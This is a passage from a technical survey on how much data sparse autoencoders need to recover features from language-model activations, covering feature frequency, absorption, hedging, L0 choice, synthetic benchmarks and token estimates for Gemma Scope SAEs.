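The number of features active at once is a more plausible cause. In Bal's data, about 70 per cent of samples contain at most one represented feature, so there is little interference in a one-pass encoder. In the running example, only 0.3 per cent of samples do. An experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues also suggests this, because their SAEs did not recover the dictionary from data with about as many features per dimension as the Conjecture data but with 10 features active at once.

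The other main possible cause is the size of the penalty, which is easier to test. The successful L1 results used penalties around ten times larger, after allowing for scale, than the largest in Plascencia's grid. The comparison with the Conjecture range is only rough, because the scaling of the two losses may differ. The two causes are linked, because more interference makes one-pass decoding less accurate and so raises the penalty at which the true dictionary beats copying. At such a penalty, shrinkage is no longer negligible, and many weak activations may disappear.

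Training the same dictionary with penalties between 0.03 and 0.3, or with a top-k encoder that keeps 8 units, would show how much of the failure comes from the choice of penalty. Twenty runs of each setting would take about ten minutes at the speed Plascencia reports for small batches.

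## What changes when features are correlated, nested or unequally frequent

In the model behind the thresholds, every feature is active equally often and independently of the others. The learner also knows the distribution of the codes and the number of features. All four assumptions probably fail for language models. Some concepts appear on many tokens and most on very few, specific concepts imply general ones, and nobody knows how many features there are or how many are active at once.

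### Every frequency has its own threshold

A feature that is active with probability f occurs in only about fP of the P samples, and the other samples carry no information about its direction. This effect does not appear in the proportional limit, where f stays fixed as P grows and every feature therefore occurs infinitely often.

Suppose we make half of the 256 features in the running example rarer, active with probability 1/1024 instead of 1/32, and keep all features independent. A sample then mixes 4.1 features on average, and the counting bound is 274 samples. A rare feature occurs an average of 0.27 times in 274 samples, so about three quarters of the rare features never occur. No method can learn the directions of features that never occur, so a single bound for the whole dictionary underestimates the number of samples needed.

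To estimate how many occurrences a feature needs, suppose the learner is given the feature's strength in every sample and treats all other features as noise. It subtracts the average sample from the data, then averages the samples that contain the feature, weighted by strength. If the feature occurs n times and k other features are active on average, the squared error of the estimated direction is about k/n. A cosine of 0.95 allows a squared error of 0.108, so here the feature needs about 38 occurrences.

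| | Common features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being active | 1/32 | 1/1024 |
| Occurrences in the full training set | 8,192 | 256 |
| Samples needed for 38 occurrences | about 1,200 | about 39,000 |
| Samples at which learning starts, by the replica equations | about 270 | about 279,000 |

The last row repeats the stability calculation for the failure solution with a separate density ρᵢ for each feature. If ρ̄ is the average density, feature i starts to emerge at

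$$\pi_i = \frac{(\Delta+\bar\rho)^2}{\alpha\rho_i^2}.$$

Halving a feature's frequency therefore quadruples the samples it needs, because it weakens the evidence about both the codes and the direction. At first the rare features need slightly more samples than the entire training set contains. Once the learner has the common features, their interference disappears from the numerator. Without noise, the formula then gives only 256 samples for the rare features. A typical rare feature would not occur in so few samples, so the number of occurrences becomes the limit. Noise stays in the numerator, so in noisy data the quadrupling remains for the rarest features. These figures have the same weakness as all replica predictions near the failure solution.

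SAE training also gives rare features little weight. In this example, an SAE that ignored all 128 rare features would lose only about 3 per cent of the squared length of the samples.

Vafaii and colleagues measured how recovery varies with feature frequency, using 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and as many units as features. They divided the features into five groups, from rarest to most common, and counted a feature as matched if its cosine similarity to a learned feature exceeded 0.8. Restarting inactive units, adding an auxiliary loss to revive them and retuning the sparsity all improved the standard SAEs, including on rare features. Their own method still matched more features in every group, though this comparison by group comes from a single random seed.

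More training data may also keep improving the learned features long after reconstruction stops improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features became reproducible across runs, under one-to-one matching, only as the number of training activations grew. Features that change from run to run are less likely to be true features.

### Nested features and absorption

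In a nested pair, a child feature is active only when its parent is. Feature absorption occurs when the parent's unit stops firing on samples that contain the child, because the child's unit already supplies the parent's direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a unit that seems to detect cities in the United States but stays off for New York and Detroit, which have units of their own. The merged dictionary from the two-feature L1 calculation therefore also appears in a trained network.

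Absorption is easy to miss from the decoder alone. The parent's decoder column can point in exactly the right direction while its encoder weights have a negative component along the child, which switches the unit off when the child is active. The parent would still count as recovered in a matched-feature fraction.

Chanin and colleagues show absorption with four known features, a parent and three children. The parent is active with probability 0.25, and each child is active with probability 0.15 when the parent is. A standard SAE learned a parent unit whose encoder had negative components along all three children. *HiPACE* (2026) predicts where absorption begins in synthetic hierarchies. Trained top-k SAEs agreed with the prediction to within 1 in 12 of 16 settings.

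Language models have no known feature hierarchy, so researchers use the first letter of a word as a label. They train a linear classifier to find the direction for a label such as "starts with S", then identify the SAE's main units for that letter. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a token counts as absorbed if the classifier gets it right, the main units stay off, and another active unit points strongly along the classifier's direction. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same labels to measure splitting, where several units share one letter, and counts a split if adding a unit raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

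Rare parent features do not seem to show more absorption than common ones. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against absorption, compared absorption rates across the 26 letters in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Absorption rose slightly with frequency (a rank correlation of 0.40), and rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1. This is weak evidence for any trend, since there were only 26 points and the linear correlation was not significant.

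In Plascencia's grid, nesting barely changed the best matched fraction, which was 0.046 with no nested pairs and 0.045 with every feature in a nested pair. At the largest penalty, the median best cosine fell from 0.58 to 0.54 with 80 per cent of the pairs nested and to 0.47 with all of them nested. No run contained a merge, defined as a column close to a combination of two features but not too close to either one.

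That definition is somewhat strict. If a parent and child have a cosine above about 0.06, as roughly 30 per cent of random pairs do, the merged column from the L1 calculation is too close to the child to count. The remaining pairs still left plenty of chances to observe absorption across 3,500 runs. The more likely explanation is that absorption requires units that already roughly follow features, and the diffuse solutions have few of those. So the result does not show that nesting is harmless for an SAE that learns features.

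The experiment also cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity, because nesting a pair lowers the child's frequency from 1/32 to 1/1024. Nesting all pairs also lowers the average number of active features from 8 to 4.1. Plascencia proposes a control that holds frequencies fixed.

### Correlated features and too few units

The replica calculations assume the learner has the correct N. Researchers training SAEs have to guess it, and Chanin and colleagues argue that they almost certainly guess too low, since even very wide SAEs on language models seem to miss features. A unit that can represent only one of two correlated features then reduces reconstruction error by including some of the other, an effect they call feature hedging.

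An example with a single unit shows why. Two perpendicular features have strength 1, and feature 1 occurs alone in 30 per cent of samples and together with feature 2 in 10 per cent. A unit pointing along f₁ has an average squared error of 0.100. The error is smallest, at 0.070, when the unit points close to f₁ + 0.3f₂. This direction has a cosine of 0.96 with f₁, so the unit passes the test for a match although it also responds to feature 2. In this setting, adding an L1 penalty does not move the minimum, because including f₂ never makes the unit fire more often.

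Chanin and colleagues trained one-unit SAEs on two features in 50 dimensions and varied only how the features co-occur:

- With independent features, the unit learned feature 1 correctly, and the decoder's offset picked up feature 2.
- With nested features, the unit included a component of feature 2 about a quarter as large as that of feature 1.
- With positive correlation, it mixed them at an L1 penalty of 0.001 but not at 0.1.
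- With negative correlation, it included a negative component of feature 2, which a larger penalty did not remove.

With two units, the SAE correctly learned both features when they were merely correlated. This agrees with the L1 condition for pairs, which allows moderate co-occurrence.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What the data need | a child that fires only with its parent | any correlation |
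| What drives it | pressure for sparse codes | reconstruction error |
| Which features have units | both | only one |
| Where it appears | encoder and decoder disagree | encoder and decoder change alike |
| Gets worse as the SAE becomes | wider | narrower |

To measure hedging without known features, they added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old column contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own unit. So they measured how far the old columns moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement expected along random directions, and compared the result with that of an SAE that kept training without new units. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far stronger at 4,096 units and below than at larger widths, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest SAE they tried.

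Changing the width therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first units to reconstruct the data without the rest, which forces those units to represent general features. But the first units form a narrow SAE, which causes hedging. In the four-feature example, giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by 0.75 for each smaller level outperformed both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several measures, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect one weight to suit every feature.

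### The wrong number of active units

A known prior gives the average number of active features. In SAE training, someone chooses this number, called L0, either directly or through a penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tests what happens when L0 is set incorrectly. The experiment uses 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between their activations and an average of 11 features active at a time. The batch top-k SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active units can vary between samples.

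With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still learned many correctly. At 5, every unit was a mixture, because mixing reconstructs better when too few units may fire. At that L0, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. So ranking SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity, the usual way of comparing designs, would place the correct dictionary below the mixed one.

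They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. The proof uses two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE that can activate only one unit at a time. Tilting the first unit by a small angle ε towards the second feature lowers the error on samples with both features by about 2ε, but raises the error on samples with only feature 1 by just ε². The argument holds even for independent features. In the batch top-k experiments, however, an L0 slightly below the true value caused no mixing when features were uncorrelated, so limiting L0 on every sample may be more harmful than limiting its average.

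The starting L0 matters too. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Sakata and Kabashima's 2013 replica result, that the exact dictionary remains a solution when the learner assumes the wrong density, does not carry over to a top-k SAE with k too small. A Bayesian learner can still use codes denser than it assumes. If the true density is 0.2 and the learner assumes 0.16, each extra nonzero entry lowers the log-probability by about 1.7 nats, and noiseless data can outweigh any finite penalty. The SAE, by contrast, cannot represent the true code. The L0-constrained learner from their 2012 paper is closer to this SAE, because a cap below the true density also rules out the exact codes.

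JumpReLU SAEs, whose units output zero below a learned threshold, penalize activity instead of capping it. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the L0 of these SAEs stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalties. This fits the idea that a soft preference for sparsity does less harm than a hard limit.

When the true features are unknown, they propose choosing L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, since columns that mix features resemble each other more. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0, or close to it with 50 features in 40 dimensions. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, which was also where classifying inputs from a few SAE units worked best. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The minimum was broad for one of the models, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling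 out values that are clearly too low.

The right L0 does not guarantee recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. Batch top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. An ordinary top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them on one of the two versions of the data. The test is very hard, because even with the true dictionary, L1 decoding would work only up to about 16 active features in these dimensions.

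### A benchmark that combines the difficulties

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built planted data that break several assumptions at once. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. The generator works in five steps:

1. It draws one Gaussian number per feature, with weak correlations between features, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold set by that feature's frequency. The frequencies follow a power law like Zipf's law for words and range from 0.4 down to 0.0005.
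2. It gives each active feature a random positive strength, typically between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and the trees are three levels deep below the root. A child is active only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings survives. The trees contain 10,880 of the features.
4. It scales each child's strength with its parent's.
5. It adds up the feature directions, which are random vectors adjusted to be more nearly perpendicular, and a constant offset.

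A feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. An H100 graphics card generates about 300,000 samples per second, and training an SAE on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes.

They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 units, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds for each. They scored each SAE by pairing its columns with features and averaging the cosines. They also treated each unit as a detector for its closest feature and computed the F1 score.

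| Design | Reconstruction | Recovered directions and detection |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| Batch top-k and JumpReLU | intermediate | intermediate |
| L1 | poor | poor |
| Matching pursuit | best | poor |

The L1 row is for a version with a deeper hierarchy, where the overall pattern was the same. When strengths varied very widely, the L1 SAEs had the best-aligned columns, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected if SAEs mix correlated features.

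With 4,096 units, no design could have matched more than a quarter of the features, so the detection scores are more informative. A linear classifier trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Such a classifier has the same form as one unit of an SAE's encoder, so a single pass can detect these features almost perfectly, and the gap to 0.88 must come mostly from what the SAEs learned. Data were also plentiful, since even a feature with probability 0.0005 occurs about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute much of the gap to hedging. They kept the SAEs narrow on purpose because they think SAE designs need to recover features cleanly even with too few units.

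The same data show why a better encoder may not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much the features overlapped by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. As overlap increased, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better, but their F1 scores and alignment with the true directions fell. Every other design reconstructed the data worse. With more overlap, each step of the pursuit can more easily find a column that fits by accident. Training then shapes the dictionary to make such accidental fits more useful, so the extra steps lower the error without bringing the columns closer to the true features.

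## Applying the thresholds to a language model

The threshold formulas depend on N, ρN and Δ, which nobody knows for a real language model. A trained SAE's number of hidden units, typical number of active units and reconstruction error can stand in for them, respectively. The formulas then give token counts, but the substitution is crude, particularly for N.

### The figures for one release

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. The paper calls the SAEs' hidden units latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the model really has. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. The figures below are for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a vector of 2,304 numbers per token that every layer reads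 and adds to.

| | Narrow SAEs | Wide SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Layers covered | all 26 | 5, 12 and 19 |
| Training tokens | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Active latents per token | several versions, 100 assumed here | several versions, 100 assumed here |
| Unexplained variance | 0.06 to 0.53 | same range assumed |

Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The two values, 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.53 at layer 22, come from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They were measured on the prompts for that paper's tasks and may differ on ordinary text. At the same sparsity, a wider SAE should leave less variance unexplained, so the range is probably pessimistic for the wide SAEs.

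The figure of 100 active latents is a round number, and the true count depends largely on the target chosen in training. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of the same widths on the newer Gemma 3 models, with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active latents for the same layer.

### From these figures to tokens

With 100 active features in 2,304 dimensions, the counting bound is 2,304/2,204 ≈ 1.05 tokens per feature. Assuming 10 or 150 active features changes it to 1.004 or 1.07, so the bound is easy to meet in all three cases.

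The limit π_F, below which message passing from an uninformed start learns nothing, is much higher. Without noise it equals 1/α samples per feature, which in tokens is

$$P > \frac{N^2}{M}.$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the density, so the uncertain figure of 100 doesn't matter. Multiplying both sides by M gives MP > N², so the data must contain more than N² numbers in total, however wide the layer is. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is about 240 million tokens.

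Noise multiplies the threshold by (1 + Δ/ρ)². If u is the unexplained fraction of the variance, then u = Δ/(ρ + Δ), and the factor becomes 1/(1 − u)², which is 1.13 at u = 0.06 and 4.5 at u = 0.53.

| | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE | Ten times wider | A hundred times wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features N | 16,384 | 1.05 million | 10.5 million | 105 million |
| Aspect ratio α | 0.14 | 0.0022 | 0.00022 | 0.000022 |
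| Density ρ | 0.0061 | 0.000095 | 0.0000095 | 0.00000095 |
| Counting bound, in tokens | 17,000 | 1.1 million | 11 million | 110 million |
| π_F without noise, tokens per feature | 7.1 | 455 | 4,550 | 45,500 |
| π_F without noise, in tokens | 117,000 | 480 million | 48 billion | 4.8 trillion |
| π_F with 6% unexplained | 132,000 | 540 million | 54 billion | 5.4 trillion |
| π_F with 53% unexplained | 530,000 | 2.2 billion | 220 billion | 22 trillion |
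| Most active features that L1 can decode | 640 | 210 | 150 | 120 |

The narrow SAEs were trained on about 34,000 times as many tokens as the noiseless threshold, and the wide ones on 34 times as many. The margin shrinks because Google used four times as many tokens for 64 times as many latents, while the threshold rose by a factor of 4,096. Sixteen billion tokens would reach the threshold for about 6 million features without noise, but for only 2.9 million with 53 per cent of the variance unexplained.

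Storage grows in the same way. At four bytes per number, the activations needed for a million features fill about 4 tebibytes, and those for a hundred million fill about 39 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for their whole project, which covered many layers and three models.

If the thresholds are roughly right, a shortage of data would limit dictionary learning on this layer long before a shortage of dimensions did. The last row of the table gives the number of features that can be active at once, using the earlier formula for L1 decoding of non-negative codes with a known dictionary. Going from one million features to a hundred million lowers this number only from 210 to 120, while the number of tokens needed to learn the dictionary rises ten-thousandfold.

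### How much weight the estimate can bear

For the narrow SAEs, the training set is more than 7,000 times as large as the threshold requires, even at the highest noise level. The replica formula is inexact, and neighbouring tokens of the same text are not independent samples, but neither problem is likely to matter with a margin that large. For the wide SAEs the margin is a factor of 7 to 34, so the same problems could matter. If the layer holds ten million features, 16 billion tokens are too few by a factor of 3 to 13.

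An SAE can fail to find the features even above the threshold. The running example is about 250 times above its threshold, and SAEs still recovered almost none of its features. π_F describes message passing that is given the true distributions, for codes of mean zero, and even for that algorithm it is only a lower bound.

An SAE trained on less data than the threshold may still recover some features. At the noiseless threshold for a million features, an average feature has already appeared about 45,000 times. A learner that knew the feature's strength on every token could find its direction, to a cosine of 0.95, from about 900 occurrences. So most of the data are needed to work out which tokens contain the feature, and a learner that starts with partial knowledge of the features can succeed with less, as in blind calibration. McDougall and colleagues do something similar when they start the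 SAEs for instruction-tuned models from those for the pretrained models and continue training on chat data. Frequent features also emerge earlier than the average one, and rare features later, sometimes much later.

The estimate is most sensitive to N, because an error in N is squared. Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE, so it may not match N. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded that feature splitting, where several latents in the wider SAE replace one in the narrower, leads to the discovery of new features. If so, 32,000 was below the true N, and 128,000 may be too.

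Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose an estimate that depends less on the width of the SAE. They compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many samples, and then count effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

If all latents have equal shares, F equals the number of latents. Bereska and colleagues report that F has a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition in toy models, and that it converges as the dictionary grows if the regularisation is suitable.

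For the sample thresholds, though, F is probably too low. If half of the 256 features in the running example are 32 times rarer than the others, a perfect SAE would give F ≈ 147, because the 128 rare features together carry only 3 per cent of the activation. Undercounting them makes N look smaller and the data look more adequate, even though the rare features need the most data. F does suit the purpose Bereska and colleagues designed it for, which is to measure how much a network compresses its features.

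### Would a network store more than anyone can decode?

According to the table, 2,304 dimensions could hold a hundred million decodable features. But a trained network might pack in so many features that no fast decoder could separate them, and then no amount of data would help.

Guo and colleagues examine this in the toy network whose interference formula appeared earlier. It compresses n features into m dimensions with a matrix W and rebuilds them with one ReLU per feature:

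$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

All features are equally important and equally frequent, and the strengths of active features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, narrow networks give some features a direction of appreciable length and shrink the rest almost to zero, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. As the width m increases, the share of represented features rises continuously until, at a critical width, every feature has a direction.

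The transition comes from comparing two costs. If Ē is the average number of active features, each one is active with probability p = Ē/n. Dropping a feature costs its mean square strength times p, whatever the width. Keeping it costs interference, which for a fully represented set of features is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2p^2n}{m}\ln\frac1p,$$

where σ² is the variance of the active strengths. The second cost falls as the layer gets wider. The two become comparable at

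$$m^* \sim \bar E\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar E}.$$

The limit for decoding k active features out of N has the same scaling, k log(N/k). Guo and colleagues also trained networks with other values of Ē, and rescaling the width by this formula made the transition points coincide.

So a network of this kind begins to drop features at roughly the width where decoding them would become difficult. The dropped features are almost absent from the layer, so N in the dictionary learning problem should count only the features the network kept.

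The scalings agree, but the constants are still undetermined. The constant in m* depends on how much the strengths vary, and the interference formula is an approximation for wide layers, so it is least accurate near the transition. There could therefore be a range of widths where the network represents every feature but an L1 decoder fails on some samples.

The toy network has to read its own features with a single threshold, and the later layers of a language model also read activations through linear maps followed by simple nonlinearities. Features too crowded for such a readout would be of little use to the model, which makes a large mismatch less likely. But networks can work despite some readout errors. By the formula given earlier, picking out exactly the right 100 features out of a million with one threshold takes about 6,900 dimensions, three times the width of Gemma-2-2B. If the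 layer does hold a million features with 100 active at once, its own readout must often be wrong.

When features differ in frequency, the toy network represents the most frequent ones first and gives them more room, and it needs a wider layer to represent them all. A language model's layer is therefore likely to lack the rarest features. Guo and colleagues cite a distillation study consistent with this, in which small models trained to imitate a larger one could not reduce their loss past a certain point if they were narrower than a critical width, which scaled as it does in the toy network. But they tested only moderate differences in frequency, and the toy network has to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model only has to keep what helps predict text. Their analysis also assumes that features are directions.

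### The case that the features can be recovered

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025; journal version July 2026) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that features in superposition are recoverable in principle. They start from a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues, which shows that if a network trained to classify objects reaches the global minimum of its loss, it represents the variables behind the data up to a linear map. Sparse coding can then undo the linear map if the layer has more than a constant times K log(N/K) dimensions, where K of the N variables are active. Since the true variables are unknown, researchers can judge the result by its interpretability, assuming that a mixture of two features is harder to interpret than either one alone.

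Some of the evidence comes from an image network. Klindt and colleagues compared the network's representation of a picture showing an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its representations of two pictures showing one object each. Over ten such examples, the similarity was well above a calibrated baseline in the network's representation (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). For language, they cite older work on word embeddings, in which volunteers correctly picked the word that didn't belong in a group 71 per cent of the time when the groups came from sparse codes and 57 per cent when they came from the raw embeddings.

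These tests are fairly mild. Adding two objects gives only weak evidence about a layer that adds a hundred features, and directions can be more interpretable without being the true ones. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their theory. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition, the case the second step is meant to handle. The condition on dimensions assumes a known linear map. When the map is unknown, they rely on dictionary learning and on uniqueness results that need enormous samples, so the number of tokens doesn't enter their argument. They also acknowledge that the encoders of ordinary SAEs fall short of optimal recovery. Their claim is about what a good enough sparse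 coding method could do, so an SAE that performs poorly does not refute it.

### Structure in the residual

The main objections concern the model Y = FX + W itself. The first is that it treats W as noise. A language model computes its activations deterministically from the text, so the 6 to 53 per cent that an SAE leaves unexplained contains nothing random apart from rounding. Some researchers call this remainder the dark matter of SAEs.

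The remainder also varies with context, unlike independent noise of fixed variance. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct the early tokens of a text more easily than later ones. For that reason, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which tries to predict an SAE's error from the activation it is reconstructing, leaves out the first 200 tokens of each text.

How much this changes the estimate depends on what the remainder consists of. If it behaves like noise during learning, and 53 per cent is unexplained, the threshold rises by a factor of 4.5. If it consists of features that the SAE has no latents for, N should be larger, and a dictionary ten times larger needs a hundred times as many tokens. It could also come from an encoder that reads the right features badly, in which case a better decoder would remove it and the noiseless threshold would apply.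 Klindt and colleagues lean towards this last explanation when they discuss why SAEs trained on different models don't always find the same features. We can't tell from the measured error, which is a single number, which of the three explanations is right, and the number of tokens they require differs by a factor of 100.

### Features that are not single directions

Days of the week and months seem to lie on circles in some models. Klindt and colleagues add the pose of an object as another variable that no straight line can represent. They concede that the linear picture may hold only approximately in such cases, but argue that compressed sensing extends to curved sets of signals, so recovery should remain feasible.

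That reply covers decoding when the shape is already known. Learning the shape with an SAE is a different problem, because the number of latents required depends on how closely they must match the points on it. Suppose a variable moves around a circle in a plane, and each latent covers the points within a certain cosine of its own direction. Covering the circle takes 10 latents for a cosine of 0.95, 23 for 0.99, and 71 for 0.999. Progressively wider SAEs would divide the circle more finely and appear to discover new features each time. Two directions with signed strengths are enough to describe the same circle. But if the variable is spread evenly around it, any rotation of the two directions fits equally well, so the samples determine the plane but not which two directions to use within it.

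A related difficulty is binding, which means recording which property belongs to which object. Klindt and colleagues point out that if the representations of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" are added together, a blue triangle with a red square has the same representation as a blue square with a red triangle. A model that tells these scenes apart must represent something more. If it had a separate feature for each combination, 10 colours and 10 shapes would need 100 features instead of 20, and by the N² rule, recovering them would take 25 times as many tokens. Nobody has established how often language models use such combination features.

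### Whether there is a dictionary to find

The most basic objection is that there may be no finite list of true features. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial to assume the data are generated by latent variables, and they compare this to positing an ideal Platonic reality. They answer that the theory also works if features are merely properties that someone can extract from the data, because it only requires the map from features to activations to be invertible.

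This answer avoids metaphysical claims, but it still assumes a fixed number of features, N, and the thresholds depend on that number. If properties of text can be subdivided indefinitely, as the circle can, then N grows with the precision an analyst demands, and N²/M is a threshold for one chosen level of detail.

The convergence that Bereska and colleagues observe is weak evidence for a finite dictionary, because F gives so little weight to rare features that it could level off while the number of rare features kept growing.

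Comparing SAEs of different widths would be a more direct test, provided that every run has far more than N²/M tokens. If a finite dictionary exists and training can find it, the set of directions shared between runs should stop growing once the SAEs are wide enough, and the spare latents should be inactive or differ from run to run. If the latents are slices of something continuous, every increase in width should produce more, narrower latents. At present, a shortage of data could also make it unclear which case holds. Each tenfold increase in width requires a hundred times as many tokens, so the widest SAEs, which would be the most informative, are also the most likely to have too few.
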